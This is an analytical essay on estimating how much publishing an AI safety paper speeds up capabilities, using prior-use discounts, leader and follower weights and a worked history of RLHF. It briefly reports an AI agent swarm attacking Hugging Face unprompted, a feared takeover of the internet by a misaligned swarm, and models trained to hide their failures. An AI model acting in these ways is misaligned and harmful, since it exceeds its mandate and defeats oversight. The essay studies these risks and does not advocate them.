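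Some evidence suggests that gains from new methods are uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports tests of innovations in language model training. Most gave small improvements that didn't depend on scale and together made up roughly 10% of the reconstructed gains. A minority, whose benefit grows with computing power, accounted for 88%, under the study's assumptions about how results extend to larger models. These figures describe what a method gives a developer that lacks it, and a lab that already uses the method usually has most of that gain. But a lab that tried a scale-dependent method on a small model, saw little benefit and dropped it would have missed nearly all of the gain.

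Explanations may also become more valuable as training costs grow. Engineers can find good settings by trial and error when a full training run is cheap, but when each run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, they can afford very few full-size trials, and a paper that rules out half the settings in advance saves more.

A lab that already uses a technique can also apply an improvement to it immediately. Suppose the checker takes up 5% of a lab's computing power and the researcher's paper shows how to halve that, freeing 2.5% for other research. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in the economic model described earlier, the lab works about 1.2% faster. If it would have found the more efficient checker on its own in ninety days, it gains 1.1 days. This is close to the one-day guess in the first example, though the inputs are invented.

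### Choosing a value

rL is easier to set as a share of aL, the gain of a leader that lacks the technique, because both are smaller when a paper's findings are minor. The table shows rL set this way for each step on the scale of prior use, with aL at ten days.

| What the lab has done | rL as a share of aL | In the first example |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the idea | none, because the lab isn't a user: count its gain as aL | – |
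| Run a small trial | none, for the same reason | – |
| Shelved the technique | up to 100% if the paper removes the obstacle, near 0% if it doesn't | 0 to 10 days |
| Used it in one team | about 50% | 5 days |
| Put it in production, alone among the leaders | 10% to 20% | 1 to 2 days |
| Put it in production, as all the leaders have | 0% to 10% | 0 to 1 day |

The gain of a lab that shelved the technique is part of aL in the formula, but it has its own row in the table because people who say "the labs already do this" often include labs that built the method but no longer use it. If an estimate of *u* includes those labs, rL has to account for their gain.

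The last two rows differ because staff who move between labs carry improvements with them, so a method that every leading lab has in production has probably been worked on by more people. If only one lab uses a method, the paper could also help its rivals catch up, which could push that lab to move faster.

Suppose the colleague says that all three leading labs use the checking method. If all three have it in production and would gain a day each from the paper, the capabilities cost is 3.7 days. But perhaps only one has it in production, one has a single team that uses it, and one dropped it because the checker cost too much. A paper about a cheap checker would then give them one, five and ten days respectively, or 5.3 on average. The capabilities cost would be 6.7 days, and the prior-use discount would fall from 63% to 33%.

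Asking the colleague only whether his old lab used the method can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher should also ask what the lab would have done differently after reading her paper. If he can't think of anything, a value near zero is reasonable for his old team, but he may know no more than she does about the lab's other teams.

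## How much a gain by followers should count

If leaders and followers would both gain ten days from the university researcher's paper, the weights wL and wF don't matter, because any weighted average of ten and ten is ten. Her colleague's remark lowers the estimate of the leaders' gain to only 1.9 days, so most of the total then depends on the weights.

Each group's weight represents how much harm a day of head start does when that group gains it. With weights of 0.7 for leaders and 0.3 for followers, a day gained by followers counts for a bit under half as much as a day gained by leaders. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it counts for one and a half times as much.

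Because the weights add up to 1, the formula has a second form. Write hL for the head start that leaders should expect from the paper and hF for that of followers. Then

C = wL·hL + wF·hF = hL + wF(hF − hL)

The bracket is the number of days by which the paper shrinks the leaders' lead. In the first example it is 10 − 1.9 = 8.1 days, so C = 1.9 + 8.1wF. Each day of lead lost adds wF to C. Prior use lowers hL but not hF, so it makes the bracket larger.

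| wF | Leaders' part | Followers' part | C | Prior-use discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 2.71 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 6.00 | 6.76 | 32% |

Two people who agree about the labs, the method and the start-ups can thus reach estimates that differ by a factor of two and a half. Anyone who claims a large prior-use discount is assuming, explicitly or not, that wF is small.

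### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the gap on cyber tasks was four to seven months.

Newer estimates focus on Chinese companies, most of which release the weights of their best models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts them six and a half months behind, across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch average of about seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release. The article's author would add two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for a while and Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

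A short gap limits how much a paper can speed up a follower. Suppose a leading lab finishes a coding model today using the checking method, and followers are six months behind. In six months they will have a model about as good, by one route or another. The paper can't bring that day forward by more than six months, so aF can't exceed about 180 days, however well the lab keeps the method secret. If the gap is four months, the limit is about 120 days, which is less than the five months that one researcher's 20% guess would give a follower two years away from the method.

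The same reasoning applies to old prior use. If the leaders adopted the method a year ago, followers who trail by six months already match the first models trained with it. Either they have found the method too, or they matched those models without it. In the second case they could still add the method, and the ceiling doesn't rule out a gain from that.

The ceiling makes no difference for an ordinary paper, which saves followers ten days or less, but it is useful against claims that a paper will save them a year.

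The gap is also short partly because followers copy leaders. ChinaTalk's author calls this "drafting", as when a cyclist rides behind another to avoid the wind. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation closes about half of that gap. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the gap will widen, the ceiling will rise with it, and a published method will be worth more to companies that can no longer copy a leader's output.

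### If only the frontier matters

The case for a small wF is that the first system to escape human control will probably come from a developer with the most capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, and both concern the leaders. AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A ten-day gain for a company half a year behind would not change when a leader reaches that point.

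Copying also helps a lab only while another lab is ahead of it. ChinaTalk's author sees little reason to expect labs with few chips to find better software faster than labs with many, because labs with more chips can run more experiments. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself if American companies stopped.

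This view is weakest where it assumes that somebody uses the interval before followers catch up. 80,000 Hours describes Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as the first to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to have one as good within months. Those months protect people only if defenders spend them fixing the software that such a model could break into. A second developer can also do great harm if it is more careless than the first. Someone who holds this view could therefore defend a wF of 0.1, but a wF of zero would mean that the second developer to reach a dangerous capability poses no danger.

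### If the lead is room to slow down

On another view, the leaders will at some point need to pause capabilities work to do safety work, and they can pause only until someone overtakes them. A paper that shrinks their lead therefore shortens that pause, when time for safety work is most valuable.

Amodei makes this argument about countries. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. But according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he also thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, he expects the Chinese projects to pull ahead and become able to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few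 Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and asks for tighter controls on chips and distillation. In May, Anthropic had described this task as largely a matter of deciding not to make it easier for China to catch up.

He puts the lead at six or seven months and would like a year or two, so anyone who accepts his reasoning should mind losing any of it. The researcher's paper shortens a lead of about 200 days by 8.1 days, or 4%. A wF of 0.6 is easy to defend on this view.

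#### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's reason was that if it slowed down to add protections and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would then lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argued that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly protections or even a pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified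 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The lead condition therefore limits what the company has promised, but it could still pause without a lead.

This supports the view that a lead gives room to slow down, but it supports a large wF less strongly. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, which are also leaders. A company half a year behind could take the lead only if Anthropic stopped for about half a year, so a ten-day change in that company's position will rarely decide whether Anthropic has a significant lead. But if Anthropic uses the checking method and OpenAI doesn't, the paper might take ten days off a lead of only a few weeks. The formula counts that gain under aL, at the leaders' weight, so the lead condition is mostly a reason to find out whether *every* leader has the method.

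#### Whether leaders use the room

A lab's lead is worth protecting for safety's sake only if the lab will sometimes give up part of it for safety. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) writes that OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Safety incidents prompted those pauses, and OpenAI would probably have had to respond to the incidents whatever its lead.

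Leading labs may also have more room to slow down than their lead in months suggests. ChinaTalk's author argues that if American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance might barely change. Parrack thinks the real American advantage is in computing power, at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which would let it regain ground after a slowdown. If they are right, most of the room comes from chips, which followers can't get from a paper.

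Parrack also warns that a lead in know-how is "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy algorithmic secrets. In that case, leaving a safety paper unpublished would do very little to protect the lead.

But governments act on the lead they think they have. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A safety paper won't change these arguments by itself, but a popular model built with its method might. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day after R1 came out, because investors thought China had caught up.

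Bauschard distrusts a general lead as a measure because a country can lead in benchmark scores and trail in robotics or factories, so the lead is weak evidence of who could defeat whom. He also cites a 2025 report which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. On that argument, losing some of the lead could make the world a little safer. But the danger he describes comes from an overwhelming advantage, and a gap of half a year is not overwhelming.

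### If every capable developer adds danger

The second reason to weight followers heavily is misuse, and it doesn't depend on the frontier or on the lead. Harm from misuse depends on what a model can do and who has access to it. Once a follower has released a model's weights, it can't take them back, and users can train the safeguards away. A leader that sells access to its model through its own servers can still cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

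Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point about R1 in *Import AI 397* in January 2025. DeepSeek had shown that 800,000 examples from a strong reasoning model were enough to turn an ordinary model into a reasoner. Clark wrote that anyone who wanted to control such systems therefore had to control the websites that served them as well as the chips, so that the examples didn't leak. He considered these controls "moot" once DeepSeek had released the weights, along with a method for producing more examples, and called the change a "one-way ratchet forward".

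The checking method is worrying on this view because it improves coding models. ChinaTalk's author thinks that coding by AI agents is where Chinese labs have gained most from following American labs and come closest to matching them. The author also notes that building an exploit (a program that breaks into a system through a flaw) is "just coding aimed at someone else's systems". A method that helps a coding model finish more tasks would probably also help it build exploits.

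More capable developers may also make agreements harder. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks a deal with China would need either strong verification or terms so narrow that cheating would bring no existential military advantage. He considers a broad limit on the speed of AI development much harder to achieve, because the incentive to defect could be enormous. A smaller lead raises that incentive, because a country that cheats has less catching up to do before it is ahead. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the US is comfortably ahead. One could as easily argue that a country far behind will refuse any limit that would keep it there. The two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026, when Chinese models were about half a year behind, so a gap of this size at least allows narrow agreements.

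The best reply on misuse is that defenders gain from AI as well. Parrack calculates that the American advantage in computing power would allow several AI defenders for every AI attacker China could field. This helps a government or large company more than a hospital with old software and no security staff, and it assumes that somebody pays for the defenders.

### Setting the weight

An author who is unsure which view is right can average the views' values of wF, weighted by probability. This gives the same answer as averaging the totals, because C rises linearly with wF. If the researcher gives a 50% probability to the view that only the frontier matters, where wF is 0.1, and splits the rest between the other two, where wF is 0.6, her average weight is 0.35 and the capabilities cost is about 4.7 days.

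She should also ask which followers would use her paper. If the worry is about the lead, only the few followers with enough computing power to overtake a leader that had stopped matter much, and a ten-person start-up hardly counts. If the worry is about misuse, any developer that releases strong weights counts, however small. A checker for coding models that takes little computing power would be useful to all of these followers, so a weight of 0.4 or 0.5 fits her paper better than the 0.3 in the first example, and gives a capabilities cost of between 5.1 and 6 days. A lower weight makes sense for a method that helps only developers with more chips than most followers own.

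An author can easily count the distance to the frontier twice. If they have already reduced aF because followers are far from any dangerous threshold, they shouldn't also use that distance to justify a small wF.

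## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a worked case

The university researcher and her checking method are invented, so her estimate can't be compared with real events. RLHF is a real technique that safety researchers developed and published, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. One of its developers has estimated how much he sped up AI progress, and a critic has argued for a much larger figure.

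RLHF starts with a language model that has only learned to continue text. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the answers they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. In the usual version, if answers A and B score s_A and s_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)). A one-point lead gives a predicted probability of about 73%. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

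OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used to train GPT-3. Yet the company's labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

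### From a 2015 post to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered testing the idea with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people straight away. In the resulting paper, programs learned to play video games and control simulated robots.

| Date | What happened |
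|---|---|
| 2015 | Christiano publishes his first post on the idea |
| June 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish RLHF for games and simulated robots |
| Mid-2017 | Christiano and Alec Radford build a language prototype but don't scale it up |
| 2018–2019 | Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI applies RLHF to language models |
| 2020 | A follow-up paper makes the method look ready for products |
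| January 2021 | OpenAI gives customers an early version of InstructGPT |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the default model for OpenAI's developers |
| March 2022 | DeepMind publishes GopherCite |
| September 2022 | DeepMind publishes Sparrow |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

The 2017 prototype used a pre-transformer neural network, and Christiano didn't think the results justified a larger version. He had hoped to finish a language model with RLHF in the first half of 2018. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and believed more strongly in language models. He started a larger team, which finished a language model with RLHF in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, then left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

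The safety researchers wanted product teams to use their method. But RLHF made the model worse at some academic language tasks, and OpenAI worried that developers would be less likely to adopt an alignment technique with this side effect. The team greatly reduced the drop in performance by mixing a little of GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. OpenAI (2022) says it then trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, using new data from conversations.

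### Christiano's estimate

In January 2023 Christiano defended this work against safety researchers who thought it had done more harm than good. He wrote that RLHF was not yet important to anyone's revenue. He argued that developers could get nearly as far with imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, and could fix the obvious problems in cruder ways. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that by then somebody else would be more certain to have developed it.

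Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have delayed AI progress only a little, because people would have underestimated language models and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed what the models could do. In October 2023 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that if AI development slowed by a year, he would expect the field to make up half to two-thirds of that year later. He also said that RLHF was going to happen eventually, so his own work mostly made it happen sooner.

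In a footnote he added long after publishing his defence, Christiano made a "wild" guess at how much his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI. He thought it had put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The percentage and the number of days are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only one person's share, and they include language-model training as well as RLHF, so they don't show how much RLHF as a whole sped up AI.

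### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT, since he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

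Habryka also denied that somebody else would soon have done the same. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was nearly two and a half), and that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline in that time. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

He added that people had spent two years telling him RLHF research was valuable because it might not otherwise happen. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to do it eventually and thought the value came from doing it sooner. But if someone else would have done the research anyway, its benefit may be smaller, along with its capabilities cost.

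### From billions of dollars to weeks

Christiano thought $10 billion was far too high. OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's managers, the original GPT-3 and the supply of good chips had also affected investment. He argued that if each got credit on this scale, the total would be many times the variation in investment to be explained.

Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products explained about half of that variation. By this estimate, products explained $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT had to account for only 8% to 20% of that to be worth $10 billion.

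Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment. He was happy to accept a $10 billion increase on Habryka's definition, since that was only 2% to 5%. He also corrected his own objection. The squares of independent influences add up, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate influences of $10 billion each could together account for that variation.

Christiano estimated that 2% to 5% more investment would bring highly general AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that such AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

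Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the extra money to go more directly into building highly general AI than most AI investment does, giving it three to five times the effect per dollar. That would turn one to two weeks into three to ten. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies enormously, which raised his average further. He was even more worried that Microsoft and Google, which he considered less careful than the leading labs of the time, had joined the race.

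These estimates are about ChatGPT, so to apply them to RLHF we need to know how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF. Habryka put this at 50% or more. Christiano gave no figure, but he thought a ChatGPT trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, so we assume 10% for him in the table.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
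| Effect of each extra dollar | about average | three to five times the average |
| RLHF's share of the effect | 10% (assumed) | at least 50% |
| Speed-up from RLHF | about 1 to 3 days | at least 4 to 8 weeks |

The estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of four to eight, and those for RLHF by a factor of 20 to 40, so much of the disagreement is about how good an assistant OpenAI could have built without RLHF. That question doesn't depend on guesses about investment.

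### What OpenAI could have built without it

OpenAI had already released text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating the answers that human reviewers had rated highest. Text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, used RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when few people had noticed how far models had come since GPT-3. One commenter, who had tested text-davinci-002 on dialogue, found ChatGPT clearly better from the day it came out. Others pointed out that OpenAI might have changed more than the training method between the two versions.

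John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, gave some support to both sides in a 2024 interview with Patel. He said an outsider could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, its underlying model. But he said one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. People would have had to edit the model's own answers over several rounds, which he called "non-trivial". He also thought the chat format helped, because labellers have an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should do, whereas "complete this text in a helpful way" is a poorly defined task.

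Habryka saw a natural experiment in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and began behaving badly with users soon after its release in February 2023. He argued that Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative to RLHF, and that the result was not a viable product. The episode is weak evidence, though. That account of the training was a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, and another commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that well-made supervised models didn't, so Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly.

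Christiano also argued that without ChatGPT the public would probably have noticed the progress when GPT-4 came out less than four months later. That is a reason to think the release of ChatGPT made little difference, but it doesn't show that RLHF made little difference. According to Schulman, OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the same reinforcement-learning methods as its instruction-following models.

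Later methods have replaced parts of RLHF. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting point. Many developers of open-weight models adopted DPO. In December 2022 Anthropic described a form of AI feedback in which a model does some of the comparing, guided by written principles. Christiano mentioned in the exchange that his team had already discussed using a model's predictions of human judgements instead of collecting new judgements.

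DPO shows that developers could do without the reinforcement learning, and AI feedback shows that they could do without many of the labellers. But both methods train on comparisons between answers, as RLHF does, and their inventors already knew that RLHF worked. They are therefore weak evidence about how long developers would have taken to train on comparisons if safety researchers had never worked on it.

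### Whether an independent lab had it

Habryka's claim about other labs was wrong as he stated it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that answers questions and quotes its evidence. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning from human preferences and published the work eight months before ChatGPT. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, it scored 90% on one set of questions and 80% on another.

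In September 2022 DeepMind published *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent that learned from human judgements and could use Google search results in its answers. DeepMind didn't release Sparrow to the public, and it attracted far less attention than ChatGPT. This supports Christiano's view that the reaction to ChatGPT owed a lot to OpenAI's decision to let everyone use it.

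But DeepMind had not developed RLHF independently. Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, co-wrote the GopherCite paper, and its first author, Jacob Menick, appears in OpenAI's acknowledgements for ChatGPT. DeepMind staff had also helped to write the 2017 paper, including Jan Leike, who later took over Christiano's team at OpenAI. Amodei, another author of the 2017 paper, later co-founded Anthropic. So by late 2022 three labs had RLHF, but all had got it from the same small group of people. Habryka had asked for examples from organisations without such ties, so GopherCite doesn't qualify.

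Researchers outside this group trained Google's FLAN and another model, T0, to follow instructions using academic datasets and no human comparisons. OpenAI reported that labellers preferred InstructGPT to both, but the labellers and the prompts were OpenAI's own. Without RLHF, companies would probably still have had models that followed instructions, but those models might have been worse for a while.

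Christiano named Schulman as the best candidate for someone who would have done RLHF anyway, since he specialised in reinforcement learning and switched to language models after GPT-3. Schulman also told Patel about this switch. Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have chosen other work if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

Christiano's own account also suggests the wait could have been long. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. People who think a method is impractical don't usually try it until someone shows that it works or they run out of easier options.

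### The estimate in 2017 and in 2022

The formula for the capabilities cost, C, can include all this, but the answer depends on the decision being made. The inputs below are guesses, with the same weights as in the first example (0.7 for leaders and 0.3 for followers).

In 2017 the decision was whether to start the research, so the comparison is with a world in which safety researchers never worked on RLHF. No lab used it, so *u* is 0. Suppose RLHF would put every developer 28 days ahead if it worked, which is the lowest figure on Habryka's assumptions. Nobody in 2017 knew that it would work for language models, and the prototype was disappointing. If the chance of success was one in four, the expected gain is seven days for leaders and followers alike, so the capabilities cost is also seven days.

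In early 2022, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish a detailed paper about InstructGPT. Suppose there were four leaders: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Google's language-model researchers, who worked separately from DeepMind. Google's LaMDA chatbot didn't use RLHF, but the other three labs had it, so *u* is 0.75. Google could read OpenAI's 2020 paper and ask DeepMind for help, so suppose it would gain five days from the new paper and the other three labs would gain one day each. Followers also had the 2020 paper but no sister company to ask, so suppose they would gain six days.

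| Input | 2017: start the research | 2022: publish the paper |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.75 |
| aL | 7 days | 5 days |
| rL | – | 1 day |
| aF | 7 days | 6 days |
| C | 7 days | 3.2 days |

The figure for 2022 is 0.7 × (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1) + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 days. An author who started from the 28 days that RLHF was worth to a developer with no access to it could claim a prior-use discount of almost 90%.

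If Christiano is right, all the gains are about a tenth as large, which makes the capabilities costs 0.7 days and 0.3 days. The 2022 paper still seems to have a much lower capabilities cost than the research that led to it.

### Adding up a research programme

An estimate of 3.2 days is fair for the decision to publish the 2022 paper, because OpenAI would have kept using RLHF in its products either way. The estimate is low because OpenAI was already using RLHF, but it had RLHF to use only because safety researchers had spent years developing it. OpenAI called InstructGPT the first application of its alignment research to a product.

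The 2017 paper was about games and simulated robots, so it seemed to do little for language models. OpenAI already had the method when the 2019 and 2020 papers on language models came out, and by the 2022 paper it was selling models trained with it. An author who thinks a paper has no capabilities cost if the leading lab already has the technique would estimate a cost of zero for all four papers. RLHF as a whole would then seem to have had no capabilities cost, although it became a standard part of training commercial chatbots.

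The formula gives a better answer, but its estimates for single papers still don't add up to the capabilities cost of the whole programme. If the figure for each of the four papers is 3.2 days, their total is about 13 days. The figure for the whole programme, once RLHF had worked, was 28 days. The other 15 days come from work done between the papers, which no decision about publishing a paper would have covered. For example, Irving's team built the infrastructure for training language models with human feedback, and others at OpenAI turned the method into a product.

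Christiano thinks there is a stronger case for harm from safety-motivated people helping to train language models than from RLHF. Ngo similarly argues that alignment researchers did a good deal to advance the frontier from inside the labs. An estimate of a single paper's effect on capabilities doesn't include this work.

Labs can also overlook a technique's capabilities cost when each points to the other's use of it. In 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind could each have truthfully said that the other had RLHF anyway, and concluded that its own work on the method had a very small capabilities cost. But researchers from both labs had developed RLHF together in 2017, and if neither lab had worked on it, the world would probably have got it later.

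Anyone deciding whether to publish a finished paper should therefore estimate how much that paper would advance capabilities, given what the labs already use. Anyone deciding whether to start or fund a line of research, or judging its record, should compare the world with the whole programme to the world without it.

This distinction matters less if the prior use didn't come from safety research. If product engineers at the leading labs invented the checking method because customers complained about false reports, safety researchers didn't cause that use, and the discount applies to their whole programme as well as to the university researcher's paper. But if the labs got the method from a paper she published two years ago, their use of it is part of that paper's capabilities cost, even though the discount on her new paper is still correct. Her colleague may know where his old lab got the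 idea.

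## Deciding what to publish, with a recent paper worked through

After her colleague's remark, the university researcher lowered her estimate of her paper's capabilities cost from ten days to 4.33, which seems to favor publishing. But if the leading labs already use the checking method, publishing will also do less good, because she wrote the paper partly in the hope that they would use the method to make their models more honest.

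### Prior use lowers the benefit too

We can compare the safety benefit with the cost by measuring both in the same units, so that one unit of benefit makes up for one weighted day of head start. Suppose that if nobody already had the method, the paper would do 14 units of good through the leaders, 3 through followers, and 2 through outsiders, meaning academic safety researchers and the auditors who test labs' models. For the table, we assume that prior use shrinks the benefit through the leaders by the same proportion as the cost through them.

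| | Nobody has the method | Leaders probably have it (u = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost through leaders | 7 | 1.33 |
| Cost through followers | 3 | 3 |
| Benefit through leaders | 14 | 2.66 |
| Benefit through followers | 3 | 3 |
| Benefit through outsiders | 2 | 2 |
| Benefit minus cost | 9 | 3.33 |

Prior use cuts the capabilities cost by 57%, but it also cuts the net benefit of publishing by almost two-thirds. Write *b* for the benefit and *c* for the cost through each group, with O for outsiders, and *k* for the share of the leaders' gain that prior use leaves (0.19 here). Then

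net benefit = k(bL − cL) + (bF − cF) + bO

Prior use makes *k* smaller, which moves the first term towards zero whether it is positive or negative. It therefore strengthens the case for publishing only if the leading labs would otherwise have done more harm than good with the paper. Leake predicted that OpenAI would use interpretability insights to head for disaster faster, and so would accept that premise. Most people who write safety papers wouldn't, and for them the big labs' prior use is a reason to expect less from the paper.

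Christiano (2023) faced the same symmetry in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. A critic replied that his work was then neutral, since its benefits would have happened anyway too, and that if others would not have developed RLHF, his work was harmful. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". By the critic's reasoning, he said, scaling up language models would make no difference to when highly general AI arrives, because somebody would have scaled them up eventually. He also rejected the claim that the work would otherwise be harmful, because any capabilities cost would have to be weighed against the benefits.

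The critic was right that an author can't use inevitability to cancel the harm and keep the good, but the two need not be equal. If RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers had an extra year to study how it fails, while companies had an extra year to sell products made with it, and one of those may matter much more than the other. Christiano also thought it was good to push developers towards a clean, flexible method instead of a cruder one that gave them no way to change what they rewarded. A paper about a technique the leaders already use can't make them adopt it sooner, but it might still change how they use it if it describes a safer version than theirs.

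### Five choices

The researcher can publish everything, publish the finding without the recipe, delay, share the work only with people she trusts, or drop it.

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan ranked the ways to publish interpretability research by effort and readership. A private document shared with a few trusted people has the smallest audience. A post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, reaches more people, an unusually large share of whom care about safety. A public preprint is the minimum for recognition in academia, and a paper at a major conference has the widest and most mixed readership. The ranking isn't strict, because a popular social media thread can bring a forum post to a large audience.

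They advised caution by default, because nobody can unpublish a result. They also thought that most of the direct safety benefit comes from reaching a small community working on similar topics. The other benefits of a wide audience are vaguer, like growing the field, or personal, like citations. A basic insight that could change how developers design or train models is riskier to publish than a tool for detecting what a model represents, and further evidence for a known finding carries very little risk.

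Hobbhahn and Chan also discussed counterfactuals. They considered whether interpretability might be important enough to justify some capability gains, and whether gains from understanding models are better than gains from scale and trial and error. They did not ask whether the leading labs might already know the result, although prior use would belong in that discussion.

A leading lab that already uses a method gains little from a paper about it, however widely the paper is shared. Wider release mostly adds academics, students and trailing labs, and the leaders' prior use doesn't reduce what those readers gain. Prior use therefore can't justify turning a private document into a conference paper. That decision depends on whether trailing labs and outsiders will do more good than harm with the method.

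Publishing a finding without the recipe usually slows outside safety researchers as well as followers, because both reproduce papers in the same way, and the safety researchers often have less money. Leaving out the recipe suits a paper whose main point is a warning. For example, if the researcher had found that a popular training method makes models hide their failures, she could report this without explaining how to train such a model cheaply.

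Delaying a paper works best when the method is already leaking. If followers are about six months behind and can learn a good deal from the leaders' products, many will have found the method, or something as good, by the time a six-month delay ends, so the paper will speed them up less. If followers can learn nothing from the products, they will be no closer after six months, and the delay only postpones the same harm and benefit.

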